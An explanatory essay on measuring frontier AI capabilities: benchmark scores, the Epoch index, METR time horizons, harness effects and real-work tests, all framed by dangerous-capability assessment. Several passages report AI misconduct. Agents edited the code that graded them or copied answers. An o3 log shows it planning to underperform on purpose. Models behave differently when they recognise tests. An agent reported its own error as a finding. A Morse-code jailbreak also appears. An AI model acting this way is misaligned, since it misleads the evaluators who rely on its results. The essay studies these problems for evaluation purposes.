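A bottleneck assessment asks whether the model can do something that experts believe is holding attackers back. For biological weapons, this might be helping a novice with laboratory work. An example shows why evaluators single out such steps. Suppose an attack has five independent steps that must all succeed, and a novice has a 0.9 chance at each of four steps and a 0.01 chance at the fifth. The attack then has a 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7%, chance of success. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this to 1%, while one that raised the chance at the hard step to 0.5 would raise it to about 33%.

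The average chance per step goes from 0.72 to 0.80 with the first model and to 0.82 with the second. The two models would score nearly the same on a tally of steps, although one makes the attack about 33 times as likely to succeed as the other does. But this result depends on experts having identified the right bottleneck. An attacker might also combine two models that each fail the assessment, using one to come up with ideas and the other to carry them out.

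A threat simulation assessment measures how much the model helps someone get through a large part of the attack. Evaluators might give novices a safe imitation of the task, let half of them use the model, and compare success rates. This is the most direct of the three, but *Frontier Capability Assessments* warns that the results need careful interpretation. Organisers who provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal have already removed some of an attacker's problems. On the other hand, a small trial may miss a real effect. Threat simulations are also expensive, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants were uncommon.

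The forum suggests moving roughly from relative comparison to bottlenecks to simulation as a model gets closer to a dangerous level. This seems sensible because a quick tally can be enough to show that a plainly weaker model is not dangerous, which leaves the more laborious work for cases where the answer is in doubt.

### Splitting up a question about cyberattacks

The question "Can this model conduct cyberattacks?" is too broad to answer usefully, so the grid below splits it by attacker and target. Each cell gives a rough judgement of how much an assessor could learn from the model's score on a benchmark of hacking exercises.

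| Attacker | Small firm | Hospital | Well-defended bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Something: even a modest score may be enough, because some firms leave easy ways in | Something: the exercises cover technical steps, but not how the novice copes when a plan fails | A lot if the score is low, much less if it is high |
| Criminal group | Little: the group can already do this, so cost and speed matter more | Something: the exercises cover breaking into software, but not deceiving staff or destroying backups | Something: only the hardest exercises are relevant, and the bank's staff would fight back |
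| State | Little: the state needs no help | Little: the main question is whether it wants to attack | Little, unless the exercises are hard for the state's own experts |

The score is most useful where the model would supply a skill that the attacker lacks. A novice depends on the model for most of the technical work, so if the model fails at fairly easy exercises despite good elicitation, the novice is unlikely to get into the bank with its help. A high score is harder to interpret because most exercises have no defenders.

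A campaign in early 2026 fits the top row. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a person or small group with low-to-medium skills who, in less than six weeks, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. They looked for exposed login pages and tried commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaws in the devices. When they met better defences, they usually failed and moved on to easier targets.

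AI let these attackers reach many more weak targets but helped them little against strong ones. This is only one case, and investigators saw so much of it because the attackers had left their plans and tools on a publicly accessible server. More careful attackers would be harder to study and might also use AI better. Still, the World Economic Forum's *Anthropic’s Mythos moment* (2026) expected newer systems such as Anthropic's Mythos to have a similarly uneven effect, lowering the barrier to attacks on simpler targets.

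Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a more detailed grid that combined five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, with types of target and methods of attack. There were too many combinations to model, so they chose nine, favouring attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. Their choice of categories reflects a view about which harms matter. They grouped hospitals with banks as "financially attractive and data-rich" targets, and separated small firms from large ones for ransomware. An assessor worried about deaths from interrupted medical care would want to separate hospitals from banks.

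Murray and colleagues estimated that AI would increase the number of criminals attacking small firms with ransomware but make little difference to the number attacking large ones. Of the nine scenarios, phishing by amateurs, who trick people with deceptive messages, had the largest estimated increase in harm from the AI available in late 2025. Yet the two benchmarks behind the estimates measured hacking skills, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people. The phishing estimates came from language models acting as experts, and the researchers advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. The scenario with the largest estimated effect can therefore be one that the benchmarks barely cover.

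A completed grid also goes out of date. Agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in a statement reported by CyberScoop that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months.

### Harms that nobody listed

An assessor who works only from a list of contingencies will miss any harm that isn't on it, much as the Allied plan of 1940 missed the main German attack. The problem may be worse for AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many of its potential harms have neither happened nor been meaningfully imagined, so nobody can make a complete list.

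Multiplying past risks by an estimate of AI's effect doesn't work for attacks that nobody attempts today. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If nobody attempts this today, the starting number of attacks is zero, and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. Someone has to estimate the new number directly, which is impossible for a type of attack that nobody has thought of.

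Companies have made few commitments to look for such harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its policy, promised a continuous process for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, and found that none committed to a process for finding new areas of risk. All 12 scored between 0 and 10% on that criterion. The companies may do more than they promise in writing, but outsiders can't be sure that they do.

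This is a good reason to keep general benchmarks alongside the list, as an early warning. *Frontier Capability Assessments* notes that tests of broad knowledge can pick up jumps in ability that specialised tests miss. Some developers watch these results during training. If a model departs sharply from the pattern of earlier ones, they can investigate it more thoroughly, add security or restrict access before they know what harm it might cause. A composite index suits this purpose because it doesn't require anyone to have imagined the right attack.

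The alarm doesn't show what the harm is, so experts still have to work out what the new ability would let people do and add the results to the list. The alarm can also fail to go off. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which testers discovered only after its release. Bomb-making was a known danger, but no score on a general benchmark would have revealed that people could get the instructions this way.

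## Building the tally: scores, composite indices and task length

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare. A rise from 50% to 55% on one benchmark may take a bigger improvement in the model than a rise from 20% to 60% on another, and models tested on different benchmarks have no common score. An assessor who wants to use general benchmarks as an early warning, or to check that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe, first has to put the results on one scale.

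### Estimating ability and difficulty together

In item response theory, analysts can treat AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

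The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e raised to the power θ − δ. So if one model's ability is higher than another's, its odds are better by the same factor on every task.

Software estimates the abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that best reproduce the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

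In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported abilities as ratings like those of chess players, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds and a lead of 200 means about three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and DeepSeek got 800. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek was therefore 460 points, which multiplies the odds by

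10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 14 to 1, so it should solve the task about 93% of the time. Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time. CAISI's margin of error was 28 points either way for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, which changes the 93% by only one or two percentage points. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time.

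A large gap in ability can look small in a benchmark's percentages. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are so easy that DeepSeek solves 99% of them, and half are so hard that it solves 1%, giving it a score of 50%. If GPT-5.5 had 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving each task, it would still score only 56%, because few tasks are of the right difficulty to separate the two models.

This makes it hard to interpret a result like the one on FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek 74%. The benchmark may contain few tasks that could separate them. Or DeepSeek may be almost as good at science, in which case the formula's assumption that each model has a single ability for everything from hacking to chemistry is wrong. The results on individual tasks might show which explanation is right, but the total scores can't.

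### The Epoch Capabilities Index

CAISI can give the same tests to every model it wants to compare. That doesn't work over long periods, because models soon score close to 100% on old benchmarks, and early models would have scored close to zero on new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way round this, which the research group Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula for a model's score on a whole benchmark is

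score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. The slope is steep when a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of the benchmark to passing most of it.

Models that took two benchmarks make it possible to compare models that took only one or the other. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a middle model scores 90%. The middle model scores 20% on a hard benchmark and a new model scores 60%. If both slopes are 1, the middle model's capability is 2.2 above the old model's, and the new model's is 1.8 above the middle one's. The new model is therefore 4.0 above the old one and should score about 98% on the easy benchmark, which it never took. An error in the middle model's scores also affects the new model's estimate. If the middle model had seen the hard benchmark's questions in training, its 20% would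 be too high and the new model's estimated capability would be too low.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is under a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula predicted scores fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variation on average. Its errors followed a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, and Google's Gemini models doing the opposite.

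The public index now uses 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose by 14 points per year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points per year.

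Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. Epoch AI's trend line, based on data from 1 September, predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of the predicted range, or slightly above it.

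That comparison is less firm because the published scores change. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166. By November the newsletter put it at 169. It isn't clear why, though there are at least two possible reasons. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so new results for one can change the scores of others. It has also adopted a new statistical method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes as having better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

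The scaling makes such shifts larger for new models. Because the two reference models are fixed 20 points apart, any change in the estimated gap between them stretches or shrinks the distance between GPT-5 and every model above it. If a refit made that gap a sixth smaller, a model at 166 would move to about 169 with no change in its estimated lead over GPT-5. Three points is roughly eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate. It is also more than Astra's original two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1, so a lead that small means little.

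### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

A reader can't tell from an index score of 169 what the model can do. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure with more familiar units in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This measure, a model's 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The model usually works several times faster than the person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it runs for two hours.

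METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, analysts fit a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

This is close to CAISI's formula, but it uses the human time t instead of a difficulty estimated from the models' own results. The model has a 50% chance of success when the right-hand side is zero, at t = 2^(α/β). If α is 3, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is only about 6.5 minutes, so a headline figure can change fivefold depending on the reliability the reader has in mind.

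A model can average 50% on tasks of a given length while always solving some and always failing others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones half the time, five attempts at each task would raise the share it solved at least once from 50% to about 66%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, that share would be 97%. An attacker therefore gains much less from retries than if every task had an even chance, at least on tasks like these.

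The table sets some horizons beside the Epoch index.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 155 |

Across a larger set of models, Ho and colleagues found that index scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Some of that agreement arises because newer models do better on almost everything. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have the same index score, yet Opus 4.5 has about twice the time horizon. METR enlarged its task suite between measuring the two models, which may explain part of the difference. It is also probably because METR's tasks are mostly software work, where Claude models tend to do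 better than expected from their overall scores.

METR ran short of hard tasks in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

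The speed of that growth is better supported than the length of any one horizon. METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that they may have doubled every four months in 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

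The two results are consistent, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. An error in the Army's weight for tanks largely cancelled out in a similar way when Lussier compared two ways of spending money. However, an error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on its harder tasks, which would also bias the growth rate. An assessor with a fixed danger level in mind needs accurate horizons as well as an accurate trend. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which models reach that level by about five months.

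Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their method predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. They did not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

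### What the choice of tests does

In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about level on some benchmarks with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. This difference could have arisen without either side misreporting anything. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, so it had evidently set the model up properly.

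CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop tests whose results it disliked. It also included two private tests, whose answers DeepSeek is less likely to have trained on, and DeepSeek did relatively badly on both. CAISI is part of a government that would probably like American models to be ahead, but Epoch AI, which is independent, scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149 and GPT-5 at 150, which implies a similar lag. This is only partial confirmation because the two groups use some of the same benchmarks.

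Fixing the list in advance doesn't make it neutral. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The next table applies other weights to CAISI's published percentages. Its figures are simple averages rather than CAISI's fitted abilities.

| Weighting | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five domains equally | 83% | 71% | 63% |
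| Each of the nine benchmarks equally | 87% | 77% | 72% |
| Science and mathematics only | 93% | 88% | 89% |
| Cyber only | 71% | 46% | 32% |

Counting every benchmark equally narrows the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek from 20 points to about 14, because three of the nine benchmarks are mathematics competitions on which every model does well. If only science and mathematics are counted, DeepSeek moves ahead of Opus 4.6. An assessor worried about hacking would look at the last row, where DeepSeek is furthest behind. That row uses a single benchmark, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks.

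Scores also depend on the harness. CAISI used the same harness for every model that had to use tools, with fixed limits on how much text the model could process. It noted that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because their setups differ. A common harness makes the comparison fairer, but each model may not perform at its best in it.

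An overall score can hide important differences between subjects, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. Lee gave the model an overall score of 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 on 164. On the mathematics benchmarks alone it scored a record 170, meaning it did as well on them as Epoch AI would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 on 167. The overall ranking would therefore mislead an assessor who wanted to know which model would write better attack software. But OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited a different selection of tests and called the model state of the art in software engineering.

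Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found another change in ranking on a test of business workflows. Astra came first with 69%. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67%, ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 60%, although Grok 4.6 was about five points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch index.

Epoch AI sets each benchmark's weight through a fitting process rather than by asking experts, which is how the US Army weighted its weapons. The fitting gives more influence to the benchmarks that are most informative about general capability. This removes one source of arbitrariness, but a benchmark can be very informative about general capability and have little to do with any harm. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A model built only for designing proteins, for example, might score too low on the general index to cause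 alarm. Separate scores for each field help with this, and Epoch AI's cyber score uses many benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

### The case for counting

Tallies are quick to produce. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation of the model a week later. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. The Epoch index is quicker still, because it mostly combines results that already exist, and Ho and colleagues' software usually fits the formula in seconds. A developer that plans to release a model next month can use such results, whereas a large trial with human participants might not finish before the release.

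Other people can also check tallies. METR publishes its data and analysis code, which let Nguyen and Fithian propose a better curve and ErnestScribbler measure the effect of errors in the human times. Outsiders have never been able to check the Pentagon's classified net assessments in this way. Being open to correction may make even a faulty tally more useful in the long run than a wise judgement whose reasoning nobody can see.

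A tally is also hard to skew towards a preferred result if the testers choose the tests and weights beforehand. Expert judgement has no equally simple protection, because an expert can always decide afterwards that some consideration mattered more than expected. Developers can still train their models to do well on known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are. Secret tests reduce the problem but make the results harder for others to check.

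The best argument for counting is probably that it shows change over time. Epoch AI found from its data that the rate of progress more than doubled after the first reasoning models, which would have been hard to establish from impressions of individual products. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling within two to three months.

Experts can also use a tally to correct their forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted how long the best time horizon would be at the end of the year. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her central guess to 24. Within seven weeks METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the roughly five hours of Opus 4.5, the leader when she made her forecast, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much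 too conservative. The new estimate was very uncertain, and its lower end was barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. But because Cotra's forecast used the same units as METR's measurements, she could see by early March that she had probably guessed too low.

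## Checking the tally against the capability and against real work

Cotra was forecasting the time horizon itself, but most people who read a time horizon or an index score want to know things like whether a model could do an engineer's job or break into a company's network. To infer this from a score, they have to assume that the test measures the ability it is named for, and that the ability leads to finished work outside the test. Both assumptions are sometimes wrong, so a score can overstate or understate what a model can do.

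### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept its designers meant it to measure. A spelling test has little construct validity as a measure of intelligence, however accurately the teacher marks it. In *Measuring what matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About half lacked a clear, agreed definition of what they measured. Some designers had taken questions from convenient sources. Questions reused from a calculator-free exam, for example, have numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers.

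Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. This omission matters most when the models' scores are close. If one model solves 60 out of 100 tasks and another solves 65, the margin of error on the 5-point gap is about 13 points either way, assuming chance affects the two results independently, so the second model may well be no better.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks' names with their results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models similarly, and should agree less closely with a benchmark that measures something else.

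Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Pairs of safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero. Sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, exact-match answers or answers graded by another model) had about twice as much effect on whether benchmarks agreed as sharing a concept.

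One popular bias test, BBQ, shows how a benchmark can measure the wrong thing. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

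These results are less of a problem for a composite index than for a benchmark named after a specific skill. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which probably explains much of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge. A composite index is meant to estimate general ability, but an assessor worried about one dangerous skill can't assume that a benchmark of that skill measures anything more specific.

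### What agents' logs reveal

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Most benchmarks record only whether the agent passed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did, and compared their findings with reports from METR, the UK AI Security Institute and others.

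Some agents passed without doing the task. In hacking exercises, some agents found the answers on blogs. Web-browsing agents went to the site that hosted the benchmark's data. Programming agents copied fixes from a project's later history, and some changed the code that graded them. An assessor who counted those hacking exercises as solved would overestimate the model's skill at hacking.

Other scores were too low. On some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%. A scoring bug in a METR task suite led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers also commonly score refusals as failures. This is reasonable for measuring how the model will treat ordinary users, but an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

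Small faults in the tasks matter more when a benchmark requires consistent success. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which agents handle requests from airline customers, using a measure that counts a task only if the agent succeeds on all five attempts. If an ambiguous instruction makes an otherwise perfect agent fail one attempt in five, the agent will pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). On the actual test, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the results of frontier agents by nearly 50%. Kirgis and colleagues also found failures in the logs that were not visible in the pass rate and would probably have been catastrophic with real customers.

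Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, is harder to detect from a log because the model may just produce the right answer. If a fifth of the questions have leaked, a model that gets all of those right and half of the rest will score 60%. One remedy is to test the model on something newer than its training data. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI did this with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, which is almost ten years old, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel is easier at that setting, but the best human players win about 85% and 95%, so Astra came closer to them in the newer game, and its skill evidently didn't come from memory alone.

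Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the second *International AI Safety Report* that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong on purpose because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Better test design can't prevent every such problem. Reading logs can help, but a long run can produce more text than anyone could read, and a model's written reasoning may leave things out.

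### How harnesses and budgets change the score

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. That result came from OpenAI's own harness. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models.

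The gap persisted with the next version. ARC Prize verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness. Fable therefore leads when both models use the standard harness, but that comparison may understate what Astra can do with a harness that suits it.

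For an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, the 100% is the more relevant figure, because an attacker can also choose or build a suitable harness. But developers who know what a test involves can design a harness around it, and the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. The ideal check would use the same harness on a task its designers had never seen.

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but the effect is common. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified that range from 33% with little elicitation to 62.2% with a lot. It also cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, which found that changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. An assessor can therefore trust a ranking more than the scores behind it, though the ARC-AGI-3 results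 show that the ranking is unreliable too when only one model gets a tailored harness.

A harness can also make weak models look better than they are. If its software makes the important decisions, every model that fills in the remaining steps will get a similar score. Parra and Xie (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, returned those decisions to the models and graded the answers against known correct results instead of checking their form. Models that had nearly tied on the leaderboard then differed more in both average score and reliability.

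Kirgis and colleagues report that each tenfold increase in hacking agents' budget, meaning the amount of text they could process, added about the same number of points to their scores. A test with a small budget may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker with a large one could do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes its results as a conservative lower bound, because they come from a single harness that was not optimised.

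### What several models can do together

Benchmarks usually score one model at a time, but a user can consult several. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten runs for each question, and calculated how well a user could do by always picking the best model for the question. This reduced errors by an average of 54% compared with the top single model on each benchmark, at the same cost. Also picking the best answer from several runs brought the reduction to 82%.

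The paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, makes this sound more dramatic than it is. When the user picks the best model for each question, average accuracy rises from 82.4% to 88.8%. The average percentage of errors removed is large because some benchmarks had few errors to begin with. On a set of C++ programming problems, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3% and errors fell by 86%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a much harder test of agents using a computer's command line, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 49.0% and errors fell by only 14%. Single-model scores may therefore understate combined ability least on the difficult tasks that are most important to evaluators of dangerous capabilities.

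The 82% figure also needs a perfect judge that costs nothing. Suppose one model solves a task half the time and another solves it 30% of the time. If each makes two independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.5)² × (1 − 0.3)² ≈ 88%

A user who can't tell which of the four answers is right benefits much less than this. A programmer with a good set of tests can tell, and so can a hacker who tries an attack on a private copy of the target's software. Someone asking for a business plan or a persuasive letter may not find out for months. An evaluator can therefore treat the capability frontier as a realistic upper limit for tasks that the user can check easily, and as a very optimistic one for everything else.

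### Scores compared with finished work

In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents some of his regular tasks to see whether they could do his job. The agents failed every task (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of the test that Epoch AI then built. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research planning and the analysis of AI data centres. Each model got roughly the same information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task with no human help. Staff then marked the work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's.

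The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The unmet 35% may also include the hardest parts. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, which would have left a manager who relied on the report worse off than one who had no report.

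The 65% average understates the models' capability in one respect, because it covers only tasks that they had not already mastered. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that work.

Hong published results for newer models in November. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch index, but on Epoch AI's own tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. No model met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

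The size of that gap is uncertain because there are so few tasks. If there were 11 tasks again, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. Fable is probably better at this work, but its lead could be quite small. The tasks also all come from one research organisation, so another employer might get a different result.

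Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) took a broader sample in *GDPx*, a benchmark covering 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, from chip design and biology to law. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched in early November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra later took first place overall despite being weak at software engineering.

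| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | About 174 | 174 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 70% | 79% |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | 65% | 82% |
| GDPx | First place | Behind Astra |

Someone choosing between the two models would need to know which row most resembled the work in question.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients commissioned, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results as of July 2026. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

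Those figures are low for models that do so well on most benchmarks, but they are rising fast. Some of the increase came from better elicitation. The testers gave each model more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and had a second agent criticise the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to run.

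The testers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. They adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, then used it on two newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human judges passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human judges' share. It ranked the full set of models nearly correctly, so it could still help to track progress. But GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the design software and inspect the 3D model to notice this, which today's agents do badly. An automatic grader with the same weaknesses as the agents it grades will tend to miss their worst mistakes.

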